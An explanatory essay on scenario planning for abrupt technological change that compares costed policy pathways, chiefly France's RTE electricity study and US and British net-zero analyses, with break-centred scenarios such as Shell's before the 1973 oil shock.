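# Scenario sets with costed trade-offs and abrupt technological change

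## What a scenario set is, and what counts as a discontinuity

A scenario set is a group of accounts, usually three to six, that planners build to compare different ways the future could unfold. Governments use these sets for decisions that will bind them for decades and for which no single prediction is reliable enough, such as how high to build a sea wall, which power plants to license, or how to prepare for more capable artificial intelligence. Some sets also include what each option would cost and what a government would give up by choosing it. Abrupt technological change makes scenarios harder to describe and cost, because most methods for doing so start from past trends.

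The practice goes back to the early Cold War. Crawford, in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, credits Herman Kahn, who was at the RAND Corporation (a research institute close to the American military) from 1948 to 1961, and after him Pierre Wack at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Computers then let analysts simulate the whole world. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, give the example of World3, the model of population, production and resource use behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972). According to *The Scenario Culture* (2019), an overview of scenario practice, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) produced six emissions scenarios in 1992 and had replaced them twice by 2014. *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), a guide from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, cites a 2008 survey in which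 more than 90% of respondents from Dutch government departments and related research institutes used scenarios. The British Government Office for Science says in *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* that it wants all civil servants to consider future change and uncertainty routinely.

### Forecasts, scenarios and pathways

Suppose a town council has to decide what to do about its primary school. A forecast is a best estimate of what will happen, normally with a margin of error. For example, the council's statistician might expect 60 children, give or take eight, to start in five years' time. A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold, offered without claiming that it will. In one scenario, the town's largest employer closes, young families move away and half the classrooms are empty within ten years. A scenario set combines this account with two or three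 others, such as one in which a new rail link brings in commuters and one in which the town's population ages. These are all context scenarios, which describe conditions the council does not choose. A policy pathway describes a course of action it could choose, such as extending the old building and selling the playing field to pay for it.

Dammers, van ’t Klooster and colleagues (2019), in *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy*, distinguish "contextual" from "policy" scenarios. A planner may choose one policy scenario or combine parts of several, but cannot choose among contextual scenarios. The council cannot decide that the employer will stay, for example, so its plan has to account for every contextual scenario in the set. A stress test checks how one policy would perform in each scenario, so it makes sense only with contextual scenarios. Dammers and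 colleagues compare it to putting an aeroplane through a wind tunnel.

Whether a scenario is a pathway or context also depends on who is planning. *The Scenario Culture* points out that global greenhouse-gas emissions are largely a choice for the world's governments acting together, much less so for one government, and hardly at all for a single firm. The British government's scenarios for advanced AI are mostly context for it, because it does not set the worldwide pace of AI progress.

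### Two ways to build a set

Driving forces are developments that strongly affect the issue and that the planner can barely influence. If each of seven driving forces may rise or fall, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations, far too many to use as scenarios. Most advice is to keep no more than four or five. Dammers and colleagues describe the problems with different set sizes. Two scenarios tend to differ only in amount, such as high growth against low. With three, readers take the middle one for a forecast. Dutch users of high, middle and low sets did this, ignored the other two scenarios, and were surprised when events took another course. With five, people forget some of them.

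The most common way to cut the number down uses two axes. The team scores each driving force for importance and uncertainty. In a guide from RIVM, the Dutch public-health institute, teams plot these scores in a matrix, and the forces that rank high on both are the critical uncertainties. The team picks two of them, describes a high and a low end for each, and crosses them to get four quadrants. Each quadrant becomes a scenario once the team has filled in the remaining forces in directions that fit. The Dutch Delta scenarios of 2013, used for flood protection and freshwater planning, cross economic growth with climate change. The four scenarios are "Busy" (high growth, slow climate change), "Steam" (high growth, rapid change), "Rest" (low growth, slow change) and "Warm" (low growth, rapid change). The British government's workshop template, *Scenarios* (2024), uses the same two-by-two grid.

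The grid is easy to draw and remember, but it depends heavily on the choice of axes, which teams quarrel over. Dammers and colleagues advise treating the axes as scaffolding that can be removed once the scenarios are built. Abrupt change poses a further difficulty because each axis runs between two extremes of something the team has already thought of, and every other force has to be fitted around the chosen pair. A break in a third force is included only if someone adds it to a quadrant separately.

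Morphological analysis works in the opposite order, listing every combination first and then deleting the incoherent ones. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the general method, and Johansen, in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, applies it to Norwegian defence planning. The analyst states the problem, breaks it into several uncertainties, and lists every possible value of each. A scenario takes one value from each list. Six uncertainties with four values apiece give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, too many for a team to read through. But the analyst only has to check pairs of values for coherence, and there are 240 of those (15 pairs of uncertainties, times 16 pairs of values in each). Each incompatible pair rules out the 256 combinations that contain it. Johansen reports that this check often removes more than 90% of the combinations. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency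 Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, stresses that it also tests whether the concepts themselves are clear.

In the Norwegian case, the four uncertainties were the actor, its goal, its method and its means, and the surviving combinations fell into six classes, from strategic attack through coercive diplomacy to crime. Johansen prefers morphological analysis to the usual approach because wars do not develop step by step from visible trends, so a method that requires a causal story for each scenario will tend to leave them out. Morphological analysis requires only that the elements of a scenario can coexist, but it produces static situations with no account of how they come about. It can also exclude surprises, because the analyst may remove a pair of elements for being "highly improbable" as well as for being contradictory. A team that finds a technological break hard to believe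 can therefore eliminate it by rejecting each pair that includes it.

GO-Science's *The new Futures Toolkit is here!* (2023) records that British officials' standard toolkit gained morphological analysis and ready-made archetypes in 2023. RIVM describes the best-known archetypes, those of the futurist Jim Dator: continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. Using all four has the advantage of making a team write at least two futures in which the present trend breaks, but RIVM complains that the scheme gives little help in locating the breaking point.

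### How sets differ

Two scenario studies can have almost nothing in common. To classify such studies, van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues examined about 70 of them and tested their scheme in detail on 18. *An updated scenario typology* (2003) compares studies by purpose, process and content, and divides these headings into 14 finer characteristics.

In this scheme, purpose ranges from exploration, where the discussion may matter more than the document, to decision support, where the scenarios may propose concrete options. Many organisations do one and then the other. Process ranges from intuitive, with storylines developed in workshops, to formal, with quantified knowledge and often a computer simulation. Content ranges from complex to simple, and a simple set can be appropriate. When the chipmaker AMD wanted to know how its rival Intel might react to a new chip, it needed a narrow set.

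Two of the typology's finer characteristics bear directly on abrupt change and are easily confused. One is whether the path within a scenario follows trends or breaks with them (called "peripheral" in the typology). The other is how much the scenarios differ from one another. A set can range from stagnation to boom even if every scenario in it changes smoothly. Van Notten and colleagues class the IPCC's emissions scenarios as trend scenarios, and they say that many exercises presented as exploring alternative futures are only marginally unconventional. They base this on their own reading of the studies, not on a numerical measure.

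One example of a scenario set with real breaks is VISIONS, a European Commission project that ran from 1998 to 2001 and produced three scenarios for Europe over 50 years. It included "bifurcations", such as extreme climatic change and the failure of European integration. But even VISIONS only presented these alongside its scenarios, as prompts for the imagination, and critics found the selection somewhat arbitrary. The team also struggled to link its storylines to numbers, sometimes with unsatisfactory results, and anyone who tries to estimate the costs of a discontinuous future faces the same problem.

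### Three kinds of discontinuity

A discontinuity is a change that does not follow from past trends or from the equations of the planner's model. It can be a jump, a lasting change of pace, or a change in how the system works.

The atomic bomb was a discontinuity in explosive power. The heaviest conventional bombs of the Second World War held a few tons of explosive, while the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima released the equivalent of about 15,000 tons of TNT, far above any trend in earlier bombs.

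American natural gas production is an example of a change of pace. It peaked in the early 1970s and stayed below that peak for more than thirty years. Then drillers combined horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing, and from about 2006 production roughly doubled by the early 2020s, though no single year's increase looked dramatic.

The shipping container, which entered commercial service in 1956, changed the system itself. Before it, gangs of dockers moved cargo piece by piece, so a port that handled more goods needed more men. Containers ended that relationship, so a forecaster in 1955 who knew future tonnage exactly would still have got dock employment badly wrong.

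The scenario literature defines discontinuities less consistently. Dammers and colleagues first define them as events of low probability and large impact, which fits the bomb better than the gas wells, and then add gradual ones, such as a regional population that grows, levels off and shrinks over decades. They also classify a reversal of the Gulf Stream in two ways. It is first their example of speculation, the category they reserve for developments too unprecedented or chaotic for scenarios, but twenty pages later they list it among the discontinuities that a European scenario study took into account. They recommend including at most three or four discontinuities in a scenario set, because more could make it too hard to explain.

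Whether a change counts as a discontinuity depends on the trend people were using and the quantity they plotted. Even a startling change may fit the trend. If a technology's cost halves every two years for twenty years, it ends up about a thousand times cheaper, but a planner who had drawn the curve correctly in the first year would have seen no break from it.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Planners face risk when they can list the outcomes and agree on the probabilities. A motor insurer, for example, knows from past claims roughly how many drivers of a given age will crash next year, and can set a premium accordingly. Planners face deep uncertainty when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Past claims would help the same insurer very little in predicting claims from driverless cars twenty years from now,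 and it is not clear who would be liable.

RIVM distinguishes cognitive uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about what will happen, from normative uncertainty, which arises because people disagree about what would be desirable. Research can reduce cognitive uncertainty but may not reduce normative uncertainty.

Attaching probabilities to scenarios does not automatically turn deep uncertainty into risk. *The Scenario Culture* explains that a handful of scenarios rarely covers all possible outcomes, and that the actual electricity price will almost certainly follow none of the exact paths the team drew. So a probability for one of those paths is hard to interpret.

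### What a planning model does

Many official scenarios get their numbers from a planning model, a computer program that works out the cheapest way to meet some need. Its equations stay fixed for the whole run: supply must cover demand in every year, say, and a plant built today lasts thirty years. The analyst supplies the costs, year by year. A search procedure then looks among all the permitted plans for the one with the lowest total. In symbols, it chooses the quantities x(i,t), the output of technology i in year t, so as to minimise

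Σ c(i,t) · x(i,t) / (1 + r)ᵗ

where c is the assumed cost per unit, r the discount rate that gives later spending less weight, and the sum runs over all technologies and years.

In a simple example without discounting, a town needs 100 units of electricity a year. Gas power costs 60 a unit throughout. Solar costs 90 today, and the analyst assumes that it gets 5% cheaper every year. After eight years it costs 59.7, less than gas. Without a limit, the search would switch the whole town to solar at once. No real grid could do that, so modellers cap how much new plant can be built each year. With a cap of ten units a year, the switch takes a decade, and the published chart shows solar rising gradually.

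Suppose that a laboratory halves the cost of solar in year three. It falls from about 77 to 39, far below gas, and the cheapest plan changes completely. The model could not have generated this drop itself, because the 5% was an input. If someone enters the new cost, the model will compute the consequences correctly. Modelers can often represent a jump or a change of pace by changing the assumptions. A change in how the system works is harder to represent. If households start to generate and trade their own power, the equation that ties demand to the grid is wrong, and someone has to rewrite the model.

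GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) makes the same criticism of forecasting models in general. Analysts can vary an assumption such as economic growth to get high, medium and low results, but the models are built on a "fixed view" of how the system operates, and they become less reliable as the world departs from that view.

Modellers have their own reasons to prefer gradual change. *Global Discontinuity*, a critique of worldwide scenario studies, lists four: gradualist theories of change, scientific reticence, the convenience of what can be quantified, and closeness to policymaking. Van Notten and colleagues give an example of closeness to policymaking. When a Dutch project presented its minister with three exploratory scenarios for the country in 2030, she asked for a fourth that incorporated the government's current strategy.

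## The case for comparing a few costed pathways

Costed policy pathways start from a decision that a government has to make anyway, such as what to build when its power stations wear out. Analysts work out a few courses of action, compare their costs and drawbacks side by side, and leave the choice to elected politicians. The Dutch minister's request for a scenario containing her own government's strategy was awkward for a team exploring the future, but it would be ordinary in a costed set, where current policy is one of the options and should be costed like the others.

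Supporters of this approach argue that engineers and economists can estimate what a reactor costs or how many batteries a windless week requires, but have no special authority to decide how much landscape a country should give up for a lower electricity bill. Experts who recommend a single pathway make that decision too, often without saying so.

### Mapmakers and navigators

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, turned this division of labour into a theory of scientific advice. The theory partly describes a practice that Edenhofer, an economist, had led as co-chair of the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions. It replaces two older models. In the technocratic model, experts recommend the policy. In the "decisionist" model, politicians set the goal and experts find the best means, supposedly without making value judgements. Edenhofer and Kowarsch argue that facts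 and values cannot be separated so neatly. An analyst who ranks policies by "efficiency" or "risk" has already decided what counts as a loss, and nobody can judge a goal properly before knowing what it would take to reach it.

Their example is a government that wants to keep global warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible, and so taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy. The cheapest energy mix includes a lot of bioenergy. But the crops need land, and clearing it can release greenhouse gases and push up food prices. The government now has to add food security to its goals, and may even want to reconsider the 2°C limit, which a decisionist adviser would have taken as given.

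Edenhofer and Kowarsch call their alternative the "pragmatic-enlightened model". They take it from the philosopher John Dewey, who judged ideas by whether they solved the problem that prompted them. They compare researchers to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. Researchers and the people affected first define the problem together. The researchers then trace the consequences of several pathways, including side effects on other goals, and publish them with the disputed assumptions stated openly. Public debate and the political decision follow, outside the assessment. Once a policy is in force, researchers study its effects, and the next assessment starts from their findings.

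Edenhofer and Kowarsch favour comparing several pathways partly because they doubt that anyone could identify the best one amid so much uncertainty. Their other reason is political. Ministers can claim that science left no alternative if experts offer a single plan, or that the science is unsettled if experts disagree. Publishing a set of alternatives makes both excuses harder to use.

The weak point is the choice of pathways. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". They want policymakers and interest groups to help select the pathways, which should reflect the positions in dispute. This is a good safeguard against researchers with a favourite solution, but a weaker one against a government that does not want some option costed, and they concede that many governments do not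 welcome scrutiny. They support the model with philosophical argument and the IPCC's experience, but do not compare decisions made with costed pathways to decisions made without them.

### Six ways to supply France

The fullest national example is RTE's *Futurs énergétiques 2050* (2021). RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, began the study in 2019 at the government's request. French law commits the country to net zero by 2050, meaning it may emit no more greenhouse gas than its forests, soils and industrial processes absorb. Fossil fuels supply about 60% of the energy France uses. The national strategy is to use 40% less energy overall and run much more of the remainder on electricity. In RTE's reference case, electricity demand reaches 645 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) a year.

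Meanwhile France's 56 reactors, which generate about 70% of its electricity, are ageing. They were on average 36 years old in 2021, and RTE expects few, if any, to run beyond 60. France built most of them within about fifteen years, so they will also close within a short period, and the country has to replace 380 to 400 TWh of annual output while demand grows.

RTE consulted the public on its assumptions before it ran the main calculations, and nearly 4,000 organisations and individuals replied. It then compared six electricity mixes in two families. In the M mixes, France builds only renewable plants, while in the N mixes it also builds nuclear reactors.

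| Mix | What France builds | Investment, 2020–2060 |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | Renewables only, with the fastest closure of existing reactors | €944bn |
| M1 | Renewables only, with many small solar installations across the country | €979bn |
| M23 | Renewables only, mostly in large wind and solar parks | €876bn |
| N1 | Renewables and a slower programme of new reactors | €825bn |
| N2 | Renewables and a faster programme of new reactors | €773bn |
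| N03 | Renewables, large and small new reactors, and some old reactors kept past 60 years | €770bn |

In the main comparison, all six mixes supply the same 645 TWh. In its fuller edition of February 2022, RTE also costed two other demand cases: "sobriety", in which people use less energy by changing their habits, and "deep reindustrialisation", in which France makes more goods at home and needs more power. Sobriety is difficult to compare in money because it lowers the bill but may also reduce comfort, and RTE considers the value of lost comfort highly debatable.

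### From construction bills to an annual cost

People usually compare power plants by levelised cost, which is a plant's lifetime cost divided by its lifetime output. RTE considers this unsuitable for comparing whole mixes. The levelised cost of a solar park leaves out the batteries that cover the night and the lines that carry the power away. Calculating levelised cost also requires an assumption about how much each plant will run. In a mix with a lot of wind and solar, a reactor may have to cut its output on sunny, windy afternoons, which raises the cost of each unit it produces.

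RTE therefore costs the whole system. It models how each mix would meet demand to work out how much each plant would run, then adds up the costs of generation, networks and flexibility. Flexibility means whatever covers the gaps between supply and demand, such as batteries or power stations that burn stored hydrogen. The costs include development, construction, fuel, maintenance, dismantling and long-term waste storage.

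Operating costs recur each year, whereas most of a construction bill arrives before the plant produces anything. To put them on the same footing, RTE converts each investment into equal yearly payments over the life of the plant, much like a mortgage. For an investment K, a life of n years and a cost of capital r (the annual return that lenders and shareholders require), the yearly payment is

K · r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

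The system's cost in a given year is the sum of these payments for everything then in service, plus that year's running costs.

RTE illustrates the effect of r with two imaginary plants. For each gigawatt of capacity, one costs €4 billion and lasts 40 years, and the other costs €2 billion and lasts 20. Both cost €100 million a year to run. If capital were free, they would be equally expensive, at €200 million a year. The formula gives these totals for the rates that RTE tests:

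| Cost of capital | 40-year plant, per year | 20-year plant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €222m | €211m |
| 4% | €302m | €247m |
| 7% | €400m | €289m |

The long-lived plant suffers more from expensive finance because its owner takes longer to pay off the investment. Reactors are in that position.

RTE also costs each plant using prices from the year France builds it, so the 2050 system still includes solar parks bought at 2030s prices. A sudden fall in panel prices in 2045 would lower the cost of later purchases only.

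On the reference assumptions, RTE estimates that the whole system will cost €60–80 billion a year by 2060, €15–40 billion more than in 2021. Much of the increase reflects higher consumption. In the middle estimate, the cost per unit of electricity consumed rises by about 15% after inflation over forty years. M0 and M1 are clearly the most expensive mixes. M23 is the cheapest mix without new reactors. N2 costs a little under €10 billion a year less than M23, a difference of about 15% of N2's cost. This implies that N2 costs slightly more than €60 billion a year and M23 slightly more than €70 billion.

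This ranking depends on counting the costs of the whole system. RTE finds M23 the cheapest of the six pathways on generation costs alone. N2 becomes cheaper than M23 only when flexibility and networks are included, so a debate about only the price of wind farms and reactors would have led people to favour M23.

### How far the ranking moves

RTE's reference case applies a cost of capital of 4% to every technology. Nobody could agree on separate rates for the coming decades, and using a single rate means assuming that the state will help all low-carbon plants get cheap finance. Some respondents wanted a rate of zero, partly so that future generations would count as much as the present one. RTE refused, but it ran variants from 1% to 7%. Edenhofer and Kowarsch had described the single discount rate as a value judgement that economists may come to treat as a fixed criterion. The choice matters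 here, since RTE reports that financing conditions can change the cost of power from a new reactor by a factor of two to three.

The cost of the reactors themselves is also uncertain. RTE assumed €5,500 per kilowatt for the first new reactors and €4,700 for later ones, based on audits commissioned by the government. Flamanville 3, the only recent French example, cost about €7,900 per kilowatt. In two earlier French series, later reactors cost 25–30% less than the first, but too few are under construction today for anyone to observe a similar fall. RTE therefore added a stress test in which every new reactor costs as much as Flamanville 3.

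Across these variants, RTE found that the gap between mixes with and without new reactors ranged from zero to very large. New reactors kept their advantage in the great majority of cases, including some chosen to be unfavourable to them.

A rough calculation suggests why the result is fairly sturdy. At 4% over 60 years, paying Flamanville's price instead of €4,700 per kilowatt adds about €230 million a year for each 1.6-gigawatt reactor. About forty reactors at that price would erase N2's advantage of nearly €10 billion. France has 56 reactors, and RTE judged that the country could no longer build at the pace of the 1980s. But if investors also demand 7% for nuclear plant and 4% for everything else, the extra cost per reactor rises to about €580 million a year, and about sixteen reactors would erase the advantage. (Interest during construction, left out here, would lower both reactor counts.)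 N2 would probably stay in first place after either setback alone, but might not after both.

Most of this was missing from the headlines. SUD Energie, a trade union, published its response, *Futurs énergétiques 2050* (2021), the day after RTE's results. It complained that RTE's presentation had stressed the 15% gap, and that commentators had concluded that nuclear power was cheapest and France should revive it. The union pointed to the range of capital costs in the full report. Its complaint about the presentation is reasonable, since the summary called new reactors economically "pertinent", which is close to a recommendation. But N2 keeps its lead in most of the variants, so the full report does not overturn the summary.

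### The columns without a price

RTE deliberately kept environmental effects out of the total cost. According to its summary, each mix has separate entries for the carbon footprint of its equipment, land use, materials, and waste and pollutants. For example, a fact sheet from a regional government office, DREAL Nouvelle-Aquitaine's *Analyse économique et environnementale*, gives the amount of copper each mix would consume in a year and counts electric car batteries separately. Readers who mind radioactive waste more than the sight of wind turbines can weigh the entries accordingly, but the study therefore gives no overall ranking of the mixes.

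The total also omits some losses that do have a price. French law limits a nuclear operator's liability to €700 million per accident, and RTE counts only the insurance for that sum. The national audit office estimated in 2014 that a severe accident costing about €120 billion would add €1–2 per megawatt-hour if spread over the lifetime output of the existing reactors. N2 costs about €15 less than M23 per megawatt-hour consumed, so on that estimate the omission does not change which is cheaper. But the worst class of accident could cost around €430 billion, and an average over decades of output gives little indication of how it would affect the region concerned.

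Industrial risk is even harder to quantify. RTE's president, Piechaczyk (2021), told the scientific council of *Futurs énergétiques 2050* that without new reactors France would have to expand renewables faster than the most dynamic countries in Europe. In RTE's scenarios, wind and solar on local networks alone grow by 2–3 gigawatts a year in N2 and N03 and by more than 7 in M0. RTE's cost estimates exclude any price rise from neighbouring countries ordering the same equipment at the same time. N03 carries a different risk because it requires small reactors that existed only as designs in 2021 and keeps some old reactors running past 60 years, although nobody had yet established the safety conditions for doing so.

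Events then roughly followed the division between mapmakers and navigators. Parliament's science and technology office questioned RTE's president three days after publication, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 126* (2021) records. In February 2022 President Macron set out his energy plans in a speech at Belfort, and according to La Fabrique de l'industrie's *Couvrir nos besoins énergétiques* (2022) these were to go to Parliament for adoption in 2023. But RTE's own report mentions that Macron had already announced faster research on small reactors on 12 October 2021, thirteen days before its results came out.

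### Net-Zero America and two British comparisons

*Net-Zero America* (Larson, Greig and colleagues, 2021), a Princeton University study, made a similar comparison for the whole United States economy. It modelled five pathways to net zero by 2050. One electrifies vehicles and buildings quickly, another does so more slowly, and a third combines slower electrification with much more biomass. The other two electrify quickly, but one restricts the growth of wind and solar power and the other reaches 100% renewable energy. Slides from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *How to Build a Net-Zero America* (2021) describe all five as least-cost paths, meaning that the team optimised each one within its own limits.

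RTE did not fully optimise its mixes for cost. It included rooftop solar panels in every mix, although large solar parks are cheaper, because it thought a France without rooftop solar was unrealistic. It acknowledges that full optimisation would have lowered the costs and widened the gaps between mixes. The Princeton figures are therefore closer to the minimum cost under each set of restrictions, while the French figures are estimates of the cost of a programme that a government might pursue.

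The American pathways cost 4–6% of GDP a year, about what the country has historically spent on energy, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Environmental Studies*. Greentech Media's *Princeton Study Charts a $2.5T Pathway to a Net-Zero Carbon US* reports that they would also add between half a million and a million jobs over a decade and prevent 200,000–300,000 premature deaths from air pollution over thirty years. The Princeton team valued the avoided deaths at $2–3 trillion, which RTE would not have done. Jesse Jenkins, one of the lead researchers, concluded that since net zero looked affordable, the next question was how Americans wanted to get there.

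Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) costed its pathways in December 2025. Its analysis covers more than RTE's, including cars and boilers as well as power plants and networks. It compares three routes to net zero with a slower scenario called Falling Behind. In all of them, energy-related costs fall from about 10% of GDP in 2025 to 5–6% by 2050, according to NESO's *Britain’s Energy System Operator publishes cost analysis of decarbonisation pathways* (2025).

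The cost ranking of the British pathways depends on whether carbon emissions have a price. Holistic Transition, which meets the climate targets with a mixture of technologies, is the cheapest if they do. Without a carbon price, Falling Behind is cheaper in the short term but more expensive after 2050, according to NESO's *Taking an economic lens to our Future Energy Scenarios*. The Energyst's *NESO publishes cost analysis of decarbonisation pathways* puts the saving at an average of 0.4% of GDP a year. RTE avoided this problem because all six of its mixes reach net zero.

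*Powering Britain* (2026), a rival British comparison by Transira Energy published by the think tank Onward, focuses on the trade-off. It compares current policy with an alternative that drops measures to promote electrification. Between 2030 and 2050, the alternative saves £320 billion in power-system costs and emits 524 million tonnes more CO₂, which works out at about £610 for each tonne avoided under current policy. For comparison, RTE cites an official French value for an avoided tonne of €250 in 2030 and €775 in 2050.

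The £610 figure needs care because Transira Energy counts only emissions from British power stations. If fewer people buy electric cars and heat pumps, more petrol and gas will be burned elsewhere, and the figure excludes both the CO₂ and the cost of that fuel. Both British comparisons find that decarbonising more slowly saves money for some years if carbon costs nothing. But they use different alternatives and different boundaries, so they gave politicians quite different headlines, much as Schattschneider would have expected.

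### How technological surprise enters

These studies allow for technological surprise mostly through sensitivity tests. RTE recalculated its costs with cheaper small rooftop solar, with no hydrogen system, and with France cut off from its neighbours' electricity. Each test changes a number or removes a component, so, as is usual with planning models, it can account for a jump in price but not for a change in how the system works.

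Some of the pathways can succeed only if other technological surprises happen. The M mixes depend on mastering hydrogen on a large scale. Surplus wind and solar power would produce the gas, and power stations would burn it when the wind drops. N03 depends on small reactors, which RTE priced like the first large ones because it had no better information. N03's place in the ranking therefore depends partly on the cost of a different kind of reactor.

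The Princeton pathways use only existing technology, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. This is a cautious choice for a least-cost model, because adding an option can never raise the lowest cost the model finds. A breakthrough in energy supply could make net zero cheaper than the study estimates, though it might also change which pathway is cheapest. But an unexpected new use for electricity could increase demand and raise the cost of every pathway.

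A scenario set can also lose range when its purpose changes. The British operator used to publish four scenarios that covered a wide range of possible futures. In 2024 it replaced them with three pathways to net zero and one that misses the target. REA's *Member Briefing FES 2024* (2024), a trade association's summary, notes that the range no longer covers the widest credible outcomes. The narrower set is more useful for deciding where to put a power line but less useful for imagining how the plan could fail.

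Defenders of costed pathways can answer that nobody has to follow a pathway forever. Edenhofer and Kowarsch build revision into their model, and they recommend exploring extreme and worst-case scenarios where probabilities are unavailable. RTE does revise its work. Its *Bilan prévisionnel 2025-2035* (2026) keeps the full-cost method but uses a pre-tax cost of capital of 6%, which is not directly comparable with the earlier 4% because that figure excluded corporate tax. In *Réactualisation FE 2050* (2026), RTE consulted on updating the 2050 study for what it calls a more constrained world.

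Revision helps most when a surprise develops slowly and the government can still change course. Energy forecasters revised their figures regularly and still underestimated solar power for years. The first results of the French study came out about two years after RTE began work, and a reactor ordered based on those results could still be running eighty years after the study's assumptions were made.

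## The case for scenarios that centre on the break

A costed pathway is most useful while its assumptions hold, but another school of scenario practitioners is more interested in what happens when those assumptions fail. They argue that forecasts and models already work reasonably well for gradual change, so planners should use scenarios mainly to think through the futures that trends and models exclude.

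Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at Shell in the 1970s, made this case in *Scenarios*, a 1985 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. He argued that forecasts are right often enough for managers to trust them, but fail at the turning points, when a whole strategy may depend on them. A forecaster can be right in nine ordinary years and wrong in the tenth, which may be the year that decides whether a company survives. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts had American output growing by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

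### Shell before the oil shock

In the 1960s Shell planned with a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which looked six years ahead and assumed that the business would keep expanding. Longer-range studies then suggested that it could not, because demand for Middle Eastern oil was heading for a level that the exporting countries would have little reason to supply.

Wack's first scenarios, for Shell's French company, combined two uncertainties, the availability of natural gas and whether France would open up its oil market. This familiar two-axis grid gave managers four futures that called for conflicting strategies, but no help in choosing between them. Senior managers also could not draw a strategy from the four scenarios produced for the whole company in 1971. Wack concluded that it was of little use to list the possible values of an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a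 barrel.

Wack's team therefore looked for what was already bound to happen. He called these events "predetermined elements" and compared them to heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once the rain has fallen, anyone can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares about a week after the storm.

For oil, the team compared each exporter's reserves with its ability to spend the revenue usefully. Indonesia needed money but had too little oil. Saudi Arabia had the oil, and the companies' reasoning depended on it pumping 20 million barrels a day by 1985. But it could not have spent the income sensibly and would do better to leave the oil in the ground. No country had both the reserves and the motive to meet the demand everyone was forecasting.

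In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supply broke down around 1975, when the exporters were due to renegotiate a price agreement signed in Tehran. In the B family, the world found enough oil. The planners did not believe the B scenarios, but included them to show managers the assumptions behind their own expansion plans.

One of the B scenarios became known as "three miracles". It required explorers to succeed everywhere at once, exporters to run down their reserves to suit their customers, and the world to manage without spare capacity, which was possible only if there were no wars, accidents or unexpected peaks in demand. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the necessary reserves. If there had been five such provinces with independent chances, the probability of success in all of them would have been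 0.3⁵, or about one in 400.

The presentation impressed top management, but Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. He decided that he had to change how managers pictured their business. In the 1973 set, the disruption was the expected future. For managers who still hoped to expand, the team added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption arrived five or fifteen years late, roughly the times needed to bring a new plant into service and to pay it off. Comparing these with the main scenarios showed how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that did not come.

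The planners also told each part of the company what to expect. The exploration business would lose most of its concessions, and oil sales would grow more slowly than the economy. National subsidiaries would have to make more of their own decisions, because the shock would affect each country differently. War and an embargo followed in October 1973, and oil prices quadrupled.

### What historians dispute

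The episode became the founding legend of scenario planning. Shell (2013), in a history of its own scenarios, claims its decision makers were ready for the worst because they had already imagined it. The business magazine strategy+business also credits the planners with advance warning of the 1979 price shock, the 1986 oil price collapse and the fall of the Soviet Union. A more careful retrospective in Harvard Business Review (2013) says the planners had envisioned the crises "to some extent", and that prediction was never really the purpose.

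Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that the highest price in the January 1973 scenario book was $6.15 a barrel. Before joining Shell, he had given its chairman his own guess of $10–12, which he says the rise matched. He also dates "the Rapids", the white-water image that Wack attaches to the 1973 scenarios, to a book of October 1974, a year after the embargo, though the planners may have used the phrase in meetings earlier. On this evidence, Shell expected a break but placed it about two years late and underestimated its size. This was still much better than a Shell study of January 1971, in which the price could not rise above $2.75 by 1975.

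Historians disagree more sharply about whether the scenarios changed what Shell did. Bretton Fosbrook doubts that they affected its operations and regards the method as more a product of business-school teaching than of business history. *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022) accepts much of this but finds evidence in his papers that Wack's work did influence the company. It adds that other oil companies were also warning governments about shortages, so Shell's foresight was less exceptional than the legend suggests.

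Shell may also have wanted the scenarios to influence people outside the company. Turnbull argues that Shell used them to steer Edward Heath's British government towards energy conservation and away from nationalising oil. Andersson (2020), in *Ghost in a Shell*, writes of a "mythologization" of the method and interprets the scenarios as a response to claims, from the exporting countries and in *The Limits to Growth*, that oil was a limited resource. A vivid account of a coming crisis can be both sound analysis and lobbying, and a government that receives one from an interested party should allow for that.

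The clearest effect on Shell's spending was expensive. One of the 1971 scenarios envisaged much more coal and nuclear power, and according to Jefferson, the head of planning later said that his team's work had led directly to Shell's investments in both. In 1973 Shell bought half of a company with a new type of reactor. It sold its stake in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor at a profit. The planners had foreseen trouble for oil but misjudged what would replace it.

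### Why most scenario sets run smoothly

Few public scenario sets have followed Shell's example. In his earlier typology of scenarios, Philip van Notten found that many "alternative" futures were only marginally unconventional. His doctoral thesis on the problem, *Writing on the Wall* (van Notten, 2005), reports that scenario studies do not routinely consider discontinuity, although the method seems designed for it. One reason, according to an article he wrote with two colleagues the same year, is that scenario developers tend to see discontinuity as negative. The thesis puts much of the responsibility on the organisations that commission scenarios. They need what van Notten calls a "culture of curiosity", because a client who only wants a report about the future will probably get a conventional one.

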